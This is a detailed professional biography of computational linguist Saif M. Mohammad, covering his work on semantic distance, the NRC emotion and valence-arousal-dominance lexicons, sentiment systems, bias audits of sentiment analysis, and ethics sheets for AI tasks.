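# Saif M. Mohammad: a professional biography

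## Training and the Toronto doctorate, 1996–2009

Saif M. Mohammad is a computational linguist at the National Research Council Canada (NRC) in Ottawa, where he has been a Principal Research Scientist since January 2024. Researchers use his word lists, especially the NRC Emotion Lexicon, which pairs words with the emotions people associate with them. They also read his work on bias in language software and on "ethics sheets", documents that set out the ethical questions raised by an AI task as a whole. Mohammad (2024) counted 122 publications and 22,733 citations in the curriculum vitae he posted that May.

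Mohammad works in natural language processing (NLP), also called computational linguistics, the study and development of software that handles human language. The field's main scholarly society is the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). He began in lexical semantics, the part of the field that studies what words mean and how their meanings relate.

Mohammad studied electronics engineering at the University of Pune in India from August 1996 to May 2000, then took a master's degree in computer science at the University of Minnesota, Duluth, from September 2001 to August 2003. His adviser in Duluth, Ted Pedersen, introduced him to computational linguistics, as Mohammad acknowledged in his doctoral thesis, *Measuring Semantic Distance using Distributional Profiles of Concepts* (2008).

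The two worked on word sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which meaning, or sense, of an ambiguous word a writer intends. *Charge*, for example, usually means an accusation in a courtroom and a cost in a report on the economy. Their 2004 conference paper combined lexical and syntactic features for supervised disambiguation, in which a program learns from examples labelled by hand. The same year they entered a system called SyntaLex in Senseval-3, a shared task, or research competition, in which teams build systems for the same problem and the organisers score them on the same data.

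Mohammad started his doctorate at the University of Toronto in September 2003, under Graeme Hirst, and finished in February 2008. In his thesis he continued to study word senses but no longer used hand-labelled examples.

### The problem: two flawed ways to measure distance

Semantic distance is a numerical measure of how close two words or concepts are in meaning. *Dance* and *choreography*, for example, are closer than *clown* and *bridge*. A reliable measure has many uses, such as helping a spelling checker flag a correctly spelled word that is unrelated to the words around it. Hirst's group had worked on this for years. According to the University of Toronto's *Semantic distance* page, his student Alex Budanitsky compared various measures and showed that a good one could support a spelling corrector approaching practical usefulness.

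The measures Budanitsky compared rely on WordNet, a database of English that lexicographers built by hand. It has more than 117,000 nodes, each standing for a fine-grained word sense, and links that record relations such as "a surgeon is a kind of doctor". A program can estimate the distance between two senses from their positions in this network. This works well for nouns, which have an extensive hierarchy of kinds, but badly for verbs and adjectives. It also works badly for pairs such as *surgeon* and *scalpel*, which belong together although neither is a kind of the other. Most languages have no WordNet.

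Corpus-based measures need only a large body of text (a corpus). A program counts the words that occur near a target word (its co-occurrences) and treats two words as close if they have similar neighbours. However, these counts combine all the senses of a word. *Play* is close to *actor* when it means a drama, but if *play* mostly refers to children's recreation in the corpus, most of its neighbours come from that sense, and the measure puts the two words too far apart.

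### How the method works

Mohammad proposed to count neighbours for concepts instead of words. That takes a list of concepts, and he found one in the *Macquarie Thesaurus*, which sorts about 98,000 English words into 812 categories. An ambiguous word appears in several of them. *Star*, the running example of the thesis, belongs to both CELESTIAL BODY and CELEBRITY. (The figures for *star* below are illustrations from the thesis, not measurements.)

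Ordinary text has no labels showing which sense of a word the writer meant, and labelling it by hand is too expensive. The program therefore starts by counting words without trying to determine their senses. It builds a table, the word–category co-occurrence matrix, with a row for every word and a column for every category. Each cell holds the number of times the row's word occurs within five words of any member of the category. For example, if CELESTIAL BODY has four members, and *space* occurs near *constellation* 15 times, *planet* 50 times, *star* 40 times and *sun* 65 times, the cell for *space* and CELESTIAL BODY holds 170.

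Some of those counts are wrong. Perhaps only 25 of the 40 uses of *star* were about the sky and 15 were about famous people, yet the program adds 40 to both columns. The table is still usable because the errors are spread over many columns. *Planet*, *sun* and *constellation* share the astronomical sense, so their counts add up in one column, while their other senses, if they have any, fall into unrelated categories.

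A second pass through the text then removes much of the remaining error. For each word, the program adds up how strongly each possible sense is associated with the nearby words, according to the first table. It then counts again, crediting only the sense with the highest total. *Star* now contributes 25 instead of 40 to the cell for *space* and CELESTIAL BODY. On the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words, the share of non-empty cells fell from 22.85% to 9.1%. Further passes brought no improvement.

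Raw counts favour common words, so the next step converts them into a strength of association. One standard choice is pointwise mutual information:

PMI(w, c) = log [ n(w,c) × N / ( n(w) × n(c) ) ]

Here n(w,c) is the count for word w with category c, n(w) and n(c) are their separate totals, and N is the total of all counts. The score is zero if the word and the category meet exactly as often as chance predicts, and positive if they meet more often. Another choice is the conditional probability P(w|c), the share of the category's co-occurrences that belong to w. Either way, each concept ends up with a list of words and strengths, which Mohammad called its distributional profile. Each column of figures here is one such profile:

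| Nearby word | CELESTIAL BODY | FUSION | CELEBRITY |
|---|---|---|---|
| *space* | 0.36 | 0.04 | – |
| *light* | 0.27 | 0.09 | – |
| *hydrogen* | 0.07 | 0.16 | – |
| *constellation* | 0.11 | – | – |
| *energy* | – | 0.13 | – |
| *heat* | – | 0.16 | – |
| *bomb* | – | 0.09 | – |
| *famous* | – | – | 0.24 |
| *rich* | – | – | 0.14 |
| *movie* | – | – | 0.14 |
| *fan* | – | – | 0.10 |

To compare two concepts, the program compares their profiles. One formula for this is the cosine, which multiplies the strengths of each shared word, adds up the products and divides by the overall size of the two profiles:

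cos(c₁, c₂) = Σ P(w|c₁) P(w|c₂) / ( √Σ P(w|c₁)² × √Σ P(w|c₂)² )

Of the words listed here, CELESTIAL BODY and FUSION share *space*, *light* and *hydrogen*, which gives a cosine of about 0.36, while CELEBRITY and FUSION share none, so their cosine is zero. To measure the distance between the words *star* and *fusion*, the method uses only the closest pair of senses, on the assumption that people do the same when judging how related two words are.

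The method uses only 812 concepts, so a table of every distance between them takes up roughly 0.01% of the space that a table for all words or all WordNet senses would need. However, it cannot tell near-synonyms apart. Mohammad and Hirst defended this tradeoff in *Measuring Semantic Distance using Distributional Profiles of Concepts*, an undated article manuscript with the same title as the thesis. They argued that a coarse concept pools the evidence from many words, so even a rare word gets a well-documented profile.

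### Tests in English

The simplest test compares a program's results with people's judgments. In 1965 Herbert Rubenstein and John Goodenough asked 51 people to rate 65 pairs of English nouns for closeness in meaning. Mohammad ranked the same pairs with four distance formulas, applying each to both word profiles and concept profiles, and calculated each ranking's correlation with the human ranking (1 would be perfect agreement). The table shows these results and those of the spelling test that followed.

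| Formula | Ranking: words | Ranking: concepts | Spelling: words | Spelling: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-skew divergence | 0.45 | 0.60 | 5.03 | 9.49 |
| Cosine | 0.54 | 0.69 | 4.06 | 9.05 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.48 | 0.61 | 4.88 | 7.87 |
| Lin's measure | 0.52 | 0.71 | 6.52 | 6.87 |

Concept profiles outperformed word profiles with every formula, but they did not outperform WordNet, whose best measures reach correlations of 0.78 to 0.84 on these pairs. The results also depended heavily on using the closest senses. When Mohammad averaged over all pairs of senses instead, the cosine's correlation dropped from 0.69 to 0.42, which is worse than with plain word profiles.

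Sixty-five pairs is a small sample, as Mohammad acknowledges in the thesis, so the spelling test is stronger evidence. Hirst and Budanitsky had taken 500 articles from the *Wall Street Journal* and replaced one noun in about every 200 words with a similarly spelled real word, which produced 1,408 errors among 107,233 nouns. The program marks a word as suspect if it is far in meaning from everything around it. If a similarly spelled word would fit the context, the program flags the suspect word and proposes the other as a correction. The correction ratio in the table is the share of errors the program corrects divided by the share of correct words it wrongly flags, so anything above 1 is better than guessing.

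The concept measures again scored higher with all four formulas, though only slightly higher with Lin's. The best score overall, 12.91, clearly went to one of the five WordNet measures, by Jay Jiang and David Conrath. Mohammad writes in the thesis that three of the four concept measures outperformed every other WordNet measure, but his figures support this for only two. The concept measure using Jensen–Shannon divergence scored 7.87, below the 8.48 of a WordNet measure by Dekang Lin. On a second summary score, which Mohammad reports but trusts less, a WordNet measure besides Jiang and Conrath's also beat all four concept measures. None of the programs was ready for a word processor. With the best concept measure, about one alarm in eight pointed to a real error, and the program caught a quarter of the errors.

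Both tests used only nouns, where WordNet is strongest. Mohammad expected his method to outperform WordNet-based methods on other parts of speech, but he had no human ratings for them in English to check this.

Concept profiles, unlike word profiles, can also be used to estimate which sense of a word dominates in a given text. Each neighbouring word counts as evidence for the target word's senses, weighted by its strength of association with them. No text marked with thesaurus senses existed for testing this, so Mohammad created some. He took sentences containing a word with only one sense, such as *clever*, and replaced it with an ambiguous word from the same category, such as *brilliant*, so that the ambiguous word's sense was known in advance.

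He then mixed two senses of each of 27 words in varying proportions and scored a program that always guesses the sense it judges dominant. With weighted votes and about 323 sentences per word, its accuracy averaged two to three percentage points below the best such a program could achieve. An earlier system by Diana McCarthy and colleagues needed millions of words of suitable text. The result is impressive, but the test favored the method because the sentences were artificial, only two senses of each word were included, and the same thesaurus supplied both the concepts and the correct answers.

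SemEval-2007, the successor to Senseval, was a more independent test because the organisers chose the words and marked the senses. On 100 English words, Mohammad's program picked the right sense 52.1% of the time, against 27.8% for random choice. It scored about one percentage point below the best system that, like his, learned without labelled examples. Some of its errors arose because thesaurus categories are coarser than WordNet senses. WordNet has one sense of *president* for the head of a republic and another for the President of the United States, while a thesaurus will usually have one category for both. For 19 of the senses in the test, the people who matched them to the thesaurus found no suitable category, so the program could not get those right.

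### An English thesaurus for German text

The method still needed a good thesaurus, which most languages lack. With Iryna Gurevych and Torsten Zesch of the Technical University of Darmstadt, Mohammad tried using an English thesaurus for German. The program looks up each German word in a bilingual dictionary and gives it all the thesaurus categories of its English translations. This creates some false senses. *Stern* means a star in the sky and never a film star, but because it translates as *star*, it is also assigned the category CELEBRITY. The program treats these false senses like any other ambiguity and relies on the second pass to reduce their number.

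The team used 240 million words from the newspaper *taz* and compared the results with measures based on GermaNet, the German counterpart of WordNet. On a German translation of the 65 noun pairs, the best cross-lingual measure had a rank correlation of 0.794 with human judgments, and the best GermaNet measure 0.764. On 350 pairs that included verbs and adjectives, the figures were 0.522 and 0.492. The margins were small, but the method was meant to lose as little accuracy as possible in translation, and on these pairs it lost none relative to GermaNet.

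Zesch also compiled 1,008 multiple-choice vocabulary questions from the German *Reader's Digest*. The borrowed measures could attempt 438 of them, while no GermaNet measure could attempt more than 357. But the borrowed measures were less precise, scoring 0.52 per question attempted, compared with 0.77 for the most precise GermaNet measure. They also often produced ties because several options fell into the same coarse category. On a combined score for precision and coverage, they did slightly better, 0.32 to 0.29.

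The team used German as a stand-in for a language with few resources because they needed GermaNet for comparison. But German also had a dictionary of 265,000 entries and a large newspaper archive, so the experiments do not show whether the method would work for a language with a small dictionary and little text, the case that motivated it.

Mohammad applied the same idea to Chinese with Philip Resnik of the University of Maryland, choosing English translations for 40 ambiguous words at SemEval-2007. Their system was the better of the two that used no labelled examples. Its accuracy was 37.5% or 43.1%, depending on the averaging method, which was about five points above chance. Hirst's group continued the cross-lingual work after Mohammad left. In 2012 Alistair Kennedy and Hirst published a version that starts from a set of known translations. According to the University of Toronto page, it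 agreed with human scores better than single-language baselines did.

### Maryland and the turn towards sentiment

In January 2008, a month before the formal end of his doctorate, Mohammad became a research associate at the University of Maryland, College Park, where he stayed until September 2009. His main collaborator there was Bonnie Dorr, and they first addressed a gap in his thesis, whose definitions counted opposites as similar. *Hot* and *cold*, for example, both describe temperature and appear in much the same sentences. A distance measure therefore has trouble telling a word's opposite from its synonym, which is a serious fault in a program that has to detect contradictions between texts. In 2008, he published a paper with Dorr and Hirst on computing whether two words are antonyms.

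Mohammad's work on opposites led to work on sentiment, since many opposites pair a positive word with a negative one. In 2009 Mohammad, Dorr and Cody Dunne published a method for generating large lists of positive and negative words from a thesaurus and "overtly marked" words, whose form shows the contrast, as *dishonest* does beside *honest*. Mohammad had used a thesaurus in Toronto as a source of concepts. That June, according to his list of talks, he spoke at the National Research Council in Ottawa on "semantic closeness and oppositeness". He joined its staff in October.

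## Emotion lexicons and sentiment systems at the National Research Council, from 2009

The National Research Council is the Canadian federal government's research organisation. Mohammad started as a research scientist in its Institute for Information Technology and was promoted to senior research scientist in October 2014 and to principal in January 2024.

In Maryland he had used a thesaurus to sort words into positive and negative. At the Council he and a colleague, Peter Turney, wanted to ask people which specific emotions they associated with words. One of the few existing emotion lexicons, the WordNet Affect Lexicon, had only a few hundred words.

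### The NRC Emotion Lexicon

*Crowdsourcing a Word–Emotion Association Lexicon* (Mohammad and Turney, 2013) describes how the two researchers collected the judgments through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for small payments. Annotators rated how strongly they associated each word with anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust, and how positive and how negative the word was. The eight emotions come from the psychologist Robert Plutchik. Mohammad and Turney liked that his list leans less toward negative emotions than some others, such as Paul Ekman's six, but they did not claim that it is more fundamental.

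Before rating a word, each paid annotator had to choose which of four other words was closest to it in meaning. For *startle*, the choices were *automobile*, *shake*, *honesty* and *entertain*. The question helped screen out careless annotators, since anyone answering at random would be wrong three times out of four. The correct answer also indicated which sense to rate when a word had several. *Shout*, for example, suggests anger in a quarrel but not in "give me a shout if you need any help". A program generated the questions from the *Macquarie Thesaurus*, which had also supplied the concepts for Mohammad's thesis.

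Five people annotated each sense of each word. In a pilot with about 2,100 terms, Mohammad and Turney compared two wordings of the question. All five annotators agreed in 61.0% of cases when asked whether a term is "associated with" an emotion, and in 55.8% when asked whether it "evokes" the emotion. Mohammad and Turney suspected that "evokes" makes people think of their own experiences, and used "associated with" from then on.

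The 2013 paper covers 10,170 word senses, of which 8,883 passed the quality checks. The work cost about US$2,100 in total, and annotators earned roughly $2.40 an hour. In parallel, Mohammad and T. W. Yang extended the list to more than 24,000 senses of about 14,000 words. Mohammad's survey *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) describes the lexicon's simple form as about 14,000 terms, each marked 0 or 1 for every emotion and for positive and negative sentiment. Mohammad and Turney derived these values from the ratings by counting "no" and "weak" association as 0 and "moderate" and "strong" as 1, then taking the majority value.

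At least four of the five annotators agreed on this two-way choice in about 85% of cases. High agreement is easy to reach here because most words have nothing to do with most emotions, so annotators who always answered "no" would also agree. Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), averaged only 0.29 for the emotions. It was 0.39 for anger and sadness but 0.14 for anticipation and 0.18 for surprise. Mohammad and Turney noted that kappa can understate agreement when one answer is far more common than the other. Still, the sentiment labels look safer to use than most of the emotion labels, with a kappa of 0.62 for negative and 0.45 for positive. Some entries are odd, such as *adjourn* and *credit card*, which the annotators associated with both anger and joy.

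A program scores a text by looking up each word in the lexicon and calculating the percentage of words that match each emotion. Suppose the lexicon marks *delightful* for joy and *shouting* and *rage* for anger, but none of the other words in "The delightful evening ended in shouting and rage". Two of the eight words are anger words and one is a joy word, so the sentence scores 25% for anger and 12.5% for joy. "The evening was not delightful" scores 20% for joy, even though "not" reverses the meaning of *delightful*.

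### Learning sentiment from hashtags

Asking five people about every word is slow, and a list of ordinary English words misses much of what people write on Twitter. Mohammad, Kiritchenko and Zhu (2013), in *NRC-Canada*, therefore built two more lexicons without annotators. They needed these for SemEval-2013, where teams had to label both whole tweets and single terms within them as positive, negative or neutral. Mohammad led the team, Svetlana Kiritchenko developed the system for whole tweets, and Xiaodan Zhu developed the one for terms.

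They collected 775,000 tweets that contained a hashtag such as #good, #excellent, #bad or #terrible, and treated the hashtag as the writer's own label for the tweet. Each word then received a score based on pointwise mutual information, the measure of association from Mohammad's thesis:

score(w) = PMI(w, positive) − PMI(w, negative)

If we write out both terms, the word's overall frequency and the size of the collection cancel, which leaves:

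score(w) = log₂ [ n(w,pos) × n(neg) / ( n(w,neg) × n(pos) ) ]

Here n(w,pos) is the number of times the word occurs in positive tweets, n(pos) is the total number of words in positive tweets, and the other two are the same counts for negative tweets. Suppose the positive tweets contain 6 million words and the negative ones 4 million. If *yay* occurs 90 times in positive tweets and 10 times in negative ones, the ratio is (90 × 4) / (10 × 6) = 6, and the score is about 2.6. A word that occurs 30 times in positive tweets and 20 times in negative ones scores zero, because the positive tweets contain 1.5 times as much text.

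This produced scores for 54,129 single words and 316,531 two-word sequences. The team made another lexicon in the same way from other researchers' collection of 1.6 million tweets with happy or sad emoticons.

The lexicons supplied only some of the features for the system's support vector machine, a program that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each feature of a text. For every tweet and every lexicon, the features included the number of words with a score above zero, the sum of the scores and the highest score. The team added sequences of up to four words, short strings of characters, capital letters, emoticons and stretched words such as *soooo*. To handle negation, the system tagged every word between a negation and the next punctuation mark, so *delightful* after *not* became a different feature from plain *delightful*.

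The organisers ranked systems by F-score, which combines how often a system's labels are right with how many of the true cases it finds. NRC-Canada scored 69.02 on whole tweets, while the same learning program scored 39.61 using only single words as features. The team ranked first on tweets in both tasks, ahead of 33 other teams on whole messages and 22 on terms. On mobile text messages, which it had not trained on, it came first in one task and second in the other. In 2014, according to Mohammad's curriculum vitae, the three placed first in five of the ten subtasks of the next Twitter competition, and in two of three sentiment tasks in a competition on opinions about particular aspects of a subject. Kiritchenko, Mohammad and two colleagues won again in 2017, against eight other teams, with a system that classified tweets mentioning adverse drug reactions.

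To find out which features mattered, Mohammad and colleagues removed one group at a time and ran the 2013 message system again:

| Features removed | F-score, tweets | F-score, text messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.02 | 68.46 |
| All lexicons | 60.42 | 59.73 |
| The two learned lexicons | 63.78 | 67.12 |
| The three hand-made lexicons | 67.45 | 65.64 |
| Word and character sequences | 61.77 | 67.27 |

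The lexicons were the most useful group, adding 8.60 points on tweets. Most of that gain came from the learned lexicons. Removing the hand-made ones, which included the NRC Emotion Lexicon, lowered the score by only 1.57 points. On text messages the hand-made lexicons helped more than the learned ones, presumably because the learned scores reflected how people write on Twitter. Each kind also partly made up for the absence of the other, since removing both lowered the score by more than the sum of the separate losses.

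Such systems are now mostly of historical interest because neural networks replaced them during the 2010s. From 2018 researchers increasingly used transformers, which first learn from huge amounts of unlabelled text and then adapt to a task with relatively few labelled examples. Today a user can ask a large language model whether a tweet is positive. These models learn their own features, so nobody has to supply a lexicon. Mohammad's lexicons have outlasted the system because many researchers want to measure the emotional vocabulary of a large body of text rather than label single messages.

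### Best–worst scaling

Zeros and ones are crude for that kind of measurement. *Annoyed* and *furious* are both anger words, but *furious* is much stronger. Finer scores usually come from rating scales, which have well-known problems. Two people who judge a word equally strong may give it different scores, and many people avoid the ends of the scale. People are also inconsistent with themselves. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) asked annotators to rate 180 terms twice, and 37% of the ratings changed the second time.

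Best–worst scaling, which Jordan Louviere developed around 1990, avoids numbers altogether. Annotators see four words and pick the highest and the lowest, for example the most positive and the least positive. If they pick A as the highest and D as the lowest, we know the order of five of the six possible pairs, and only B and C remain undecided. The score is a simple count:

score(w) = (times chosen as highest − times chosen as lowest) / times shown

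In the 2017 experiment, each term appeared in eight sets of four, and ten people judged each set, so each term received 80 judgments. A term chosen as most positive 50 times and as least positive 6 times would score (50 − 6) / 80 = 0.55, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad scored 3,207 words and short phrases with both best–worst scaling and a rating scale, using the same total number of responses for each. To measure split-half reliability, they randomly divided the responses into two halves, computed scores from each half, and correlated the two sets of scores. The correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. Best–worst scaling still reached 0.95 with only 30% as many responses.

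For single words, though, the figures were close, at 0.98 and 0.96. The big differences were in phrases, especially positive phrases with a negation, such as *nothing wrong*, where the figures were 0.79 and 0.17. The comparison also treats one choice among four words as equal to one rating of one word, although the choice may take more effort, which Kiritchenko and Mohammad acknowledged they had not measured. Reliable scores may still be wrong, and there is no independent list of true scores to check them against.

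### Valence, arousal and dominance

Mohammad (2018), in *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance*, applied the method to about 20,000 English words to create the NRC VAD Lexicon. The lexicon rates each word on three scales, versions of which psychologists have used since the 1950s. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant (*banquet* is higher than *funeral*), arousal from calm to active (*nervous* is higher than *lazy*), and dominance from powerless to powerful (*queen* is higher than *delicate*).

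*NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) added about 25,000 words and 10,000 common phrases, for a total of 55,001 terms. About eight people rated each new term on a seven-point scale instead of using best–worst scaling, a change Mohammad does not explain. The table compares the reliability of both versions with that of a list Amy Beth Warriner and colleagues compiled in 2013 using a nine-point scale.

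| List | Method | Terms | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warriner and colleagues | Rating scale | 13,915 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| VAD version 1, same terms | Best–worst scaling | 13,915 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| VAD version 1, all terms | Best–worst scaling | 20,007 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| VAD version 2, new terms | Rating scale | about 35,000 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The 2018 figures clearly improve on Warriner's. But the 2025 figures, which come from a rating scale, are higher still and do not fit well with the 2017 experiment. The words and instructions differed, so the figures are not a fair comparison of the methods. For instance, in 2025 Mohammad asked people to choose the answer that most English speakers would agree with, which may have made the ratings more similar. Still, the 2025 figures suggest that the choice of method matters less than the earlier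 results implied, at least for words rated with careful quality control.

Best–worst scores are relative to the other words on the list, and by construction they average to the middle of the scale. On the seven-point scale, zero means that a word is neutral. Because the lexicon combines the two methods, a score of 0.3 in the older part may not mean quite the same as 0.3 in the newer part.

Two reliable lists may still measure different things. For the words that version 1 shares with Warriner's list, Mohammad found correlations between the two lists of 0.81 for valence and 0.62 for arousal, but only 0.33 for dominance. He thought that Warriner's annotators might not have understood how dominance differs from valence, since their scores on those two scales had a correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.48 in his own data.

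A group at the University of Vermont considered even that too high for supposedly independent scales. In *Ousiometrics* (2021; published in *Science Advances* in 2026), Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues reanalysed the 2018 scores and found correlations of 0.49 between valence and dominance, 0.30 between arousal and dominance, and −0.27 between valence and arousal. They considered these correlations real and attributed the problem to the descriptions given to annotators. The low end of dominance, for example, covered both *weak* and *guided*. They rotated the three axes until the correlations disappeared and named the new ones goodness, aggression and structure. They then rotated the first two by a further 45 degrees to get axes of power and danger, which they found fit word use in real texts better.

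In a May 2026 University of Vermont news article, *Human Language is Biased Towards Safety, Major Study Reveals*, Joshua Brown wrote that the new results explain over 90% of the variance in meaning, against roughly 72% for the old model. This comparison is misleading because it covers only the two leading axes of each system. Rotating three axes loses no information, so with all three, both systems account for 100% of the variation in the scores. The study is a good argument against treating valence, arousal and dominance as independent, but not against the word scores themselves, which Dodds and colleagues relied on. They welcomed the use of best–worst scaling but left version 2 aside because it mixes that method with another.

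### Uses and criticism

Other researchers have applied the lexicons to questions unrelated to sentiment competitions. *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024) compares posts on Twitter and the Chinese network Weibo. The study scores a post by multiplying each word's VAD score by the number of times the word occurs, adding the results and dividing by the length of the post. For Weibo, it uses a translated lexicon in which each Chinese word has the score of its English counterpart. This puts both countries on one scale, but it makes a strong assumption for a study of cultural differences, that Chinese and American readers feel the same about the words.

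Artists have used the emotion lexicon too. Hannah Davis and Mohammad built TransProse, a program that turns the changing emotions of a novel into music. In September 2016, an orchestra at the Louvre in Paris performed music that a human composer had written using TransProse. The Wishing Wall, an art project that also uses the lexicon, went on display in Stockholm and Athens.

As the emotion lexicon became more widely used, it drew closer scrutiny, including from Zad and colleagues, who criticised biased and wrong entries in *Hell Hath No Fury?* (2021). Öhman and Mohammad's *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity* (2026) cites that work for the point that many entries depend on sense and context. The two asked people to judge 50 words first alone and then in sentences. Context changed the judgment (positive, negative, both or neither) in 56.8% of cases, compared with 19.9% for control words. The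 result shows how far a fixed score can be from what a reader takes a word to mean, but not how often context changes judgments in ordinary English, because the researchers had picked words that were likely to shift.

A lexicon also fails when a writer conveys emotion without emotional vocabulary. Keeman's *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) presented 192 short scenes of this kind, each meant to convey one of Plutchik's eight emotions. In one, a man finds his daughter's college fund empty and his brother's signature on the withdrawal form. Keeman found that the scenes contained slightly fewer words from the NRC Emotion Lexicon than neutral versions of the same situations. The lexicon did not distinguish the eight emotions from one another, with only weak differences in its counts for anger and trust.

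This result partly follows from the study's design, because Keeman used the same lexicon to help remove emotional words from the scenes. A context-aware transformer was better at separating emotional scenes from neutral ones, but it identified the right emotion only 5.2% of the time, compared with 82.5% on texts that contained emotion words. So the newer methods also depend heavily on vocabulary, at least for identifying which emotion is present.

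Mohammad would not recommend a lexicon for such a task. He published guidance on using lexicons in 2020 and 2023, and repeated the main points with the 2025 VAD lexicon. He advises researchers not to draw conclusions about a single sentence from the scores of its words. He recommends that they use large amounts of text, preferably thousands of words or more, and compare one period or group with another. They should report what they counted, such as "the use of high-valence words grew by 20%", rather than claim that people became happier. He also advises them to correct or remove entries for words that have a different main sense in the field they study.

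This advice addresses much of the criticism about context, because many misreadings even out in a large comparison, but it does less to correct biased entries. If a lexicon gives the name of a social group a negative score, every text that mentions the group looks more negative, and adding more text repeats the error. Mohammad acknowledges that the VAD lexicon may contain such associations and asks users to interpret scores for identity groups with care. By 2018 he and Kiritchenko were also testing complete sentiment systems for this kind of bias.

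## Bias audits and ethics sheets, 2018–2022

The two could test many complete systems because they were helping to run a competition. With Felipe Bravo-Marquez and Mohammad Salameh, they organised SemEval-2018 Task 1, "Affect in Tweets", which drew 75 teams according to Mohammad's website. In some subtasks, systems had to score a tweet from 0 to 1 for the intensity of its anger, fear, joy or sadness, or for its valence. The organisers gave the teams in these subtasks two English test sets. The first contained ordinary tweets and was used to rank the teams. The organisers described the second only as a set of unknown origin, and revealed its purpose after the competition.

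### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

The second set was the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) present in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*. They generated its 8,640 short sentences from eleven templates. Seven templates combine a person with one of 20 emotion words, as in "The conversation with [person] was [emotion word]", and the other four are neutral, such as "I saw [person] in the market". The person is either one of 20 phrases like *my mom* and *my dad* or one of 40 first names that an earlier study had associated with African Americans (*Ebony*, *Jamel*) or European Americans (*Amanda*, *Adam*).

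To test for gender bias, Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared each submission's scores on 1,584 pairs of sentences such as "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated", where nothing justifies different scores for sadness. For race, they compared each sentence's average score over all the African American names with its average over the European American names, which gave 144 comparisons. They then used a t-test to check whether the differences leaned in one direction more than chance would explain, with a very strict threshold because they were running 438 tests.

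Of the 219 submissions, 167 (76%) gave significantly different scores to the two genders and 186 (85%) to the two racial groups. The table shows how many submissions scored each group higher.

| Score predicted | Submissions | Higher for women | Higher for men | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 21 | 13 | 28 | 7 |
| Fear | 46 | 12 | 23 | 29 | 12 |
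| Joy | 45 | 25 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Sadness | 46 | 18 | 16 | 35 | 5 |
| Valence | 36 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 29 |

The pattern was clearest for race, with most submissions giving sentences with African American names higher scores for anger, fear and sadness, and lower scores for joy and valence. In each of the five tasks, at most one of the five systems that were most accurate on real tweets passed the race test.

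The differences were small, averaging 0.03 or less on the 0-to-1 scale among submissions with a significant bias, although the largest gap for a single pair was 0.34. Kiritchenko and Mohammad left open whether an average shift of this size does any harm. It would rarely matter for a single tweet, but researchers often average the scores of thousands of texts, and averaging does not remove a consistent bias.

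The "two hundred systems" of the title came from only 50 teams, so a team that entered all five tasks could count five times. The t-test treats the pairs as independent, which they are not. A system that scores *my mom* above *my dad* will probably do so in most of the 144 sentence frames, so the 1,584 comparisons provide much less evidence than the same number of independent ones would. The test also measures how consistently a system scores one gender higher, not how much the swapped word changes the score. On anger, the submissions that passed the gender test had average gaps of about 0.04 in each direction, roughly twice as large as the gaps in submissions that leaned towards women. They passed because these gaps cancelled out, and most of them also did poorly on real tweets.

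The study's design also cannot identify the cause of the bias. A simple baseline that learned only from the competition's tweets had small biases, but its racial biases were mostly in the opposite direction to those of most submissions. It gave European American names higher scores for anger, fear and sadness, and African American names higher scores for valence. It matched most submissions only on joy. The training tweets alone are therefore unlikely to explain the usual pattern. Most teams added other resources, including neural networks trained on other text and, in many cases, Mohammad's lexicons. Kiritchenko and Mohammad listed lexicons among the possible sources of bias but did not test them separately. The names may also differ in ways other than race, such as how often they occur in the text a system learned from.

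The corpus covers two genders and two racial groups, in artificial English sentences about people. It does not test whether a system understands text written *by* different groups equally well. Kiritchenko and Mohammad presented the corpus as one check among several. According to Mohammad's website, an outside article used it in 2019 to examine Google's and Amazon's commercial sentiment services.

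Mohammad was taking on a more public role in AI ethics. In February 2019 he chaired the Canada–UK Symposium on Ethics in AI in Ottawa, for researchers, policymakers, human rights advocates, companies and law enforcement. The British partner held a follow-up in London that March. In its announcement of the event, *Canada-United Kingdom symposium on practical AI ethics* (2019), Digital Catapult complained that there were plenty of ethics guidelines but few tools for putting them into practice. In 2020 Mohammad joined a plenary panel on responsible publishing at EMNLP, a major NLP conference. Two of his fellow panellists, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, had helped create the kinds of documentation that he was about to propose supplementing. In November 2021 he spoke to Canadian appellate judges in Halifax on "How to Develop a Healthy Mistrust of AI".

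### The case for ethics sheets

Bender's data statements and the similar "datasheets" of Timnit Gebru and colleagues record what a dataset contains and what it is for. Mitchell's model cards do the same for a trained system and report how well it performs under different conditions. Mohammad called these documents "pivotal inventions" in *Ethics Sheets for AI Tasks* (Mohammad, 2021), which he published at the ACL's 2022 conference in Dublin, but he argued that they come too late and don't cover enough.

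By the time a team fills in a model card, the system already exists, and the team wants reviewers and users to like it. This encourages flattering or boilerplate text. Some questions also concern the whole task rather than one system. Before building software that infers personality from writing, for example, a developer should ask whether the science of personality is good enough, which theory to rely on, who might misuse the result and whether to automate this at all. A card for a finished product is a poor place to raise these questions, and every team working on the task would have to answer them again.

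Mohammad's solution is an ethics sheet for the task, a document he compares to a survey article. It starts with a preface on who wrote it and their relevant experience, then defines the task, sets the scope and describes the benefits. The main part collects ethical considerations from the literature, along with the trade-offs between choices and known ways to reduce harm. Mohammad supplied a template of 50 considerations, and writers can drop any that do not apply. Ideally, each sheet would have one version for developers and another for the public.

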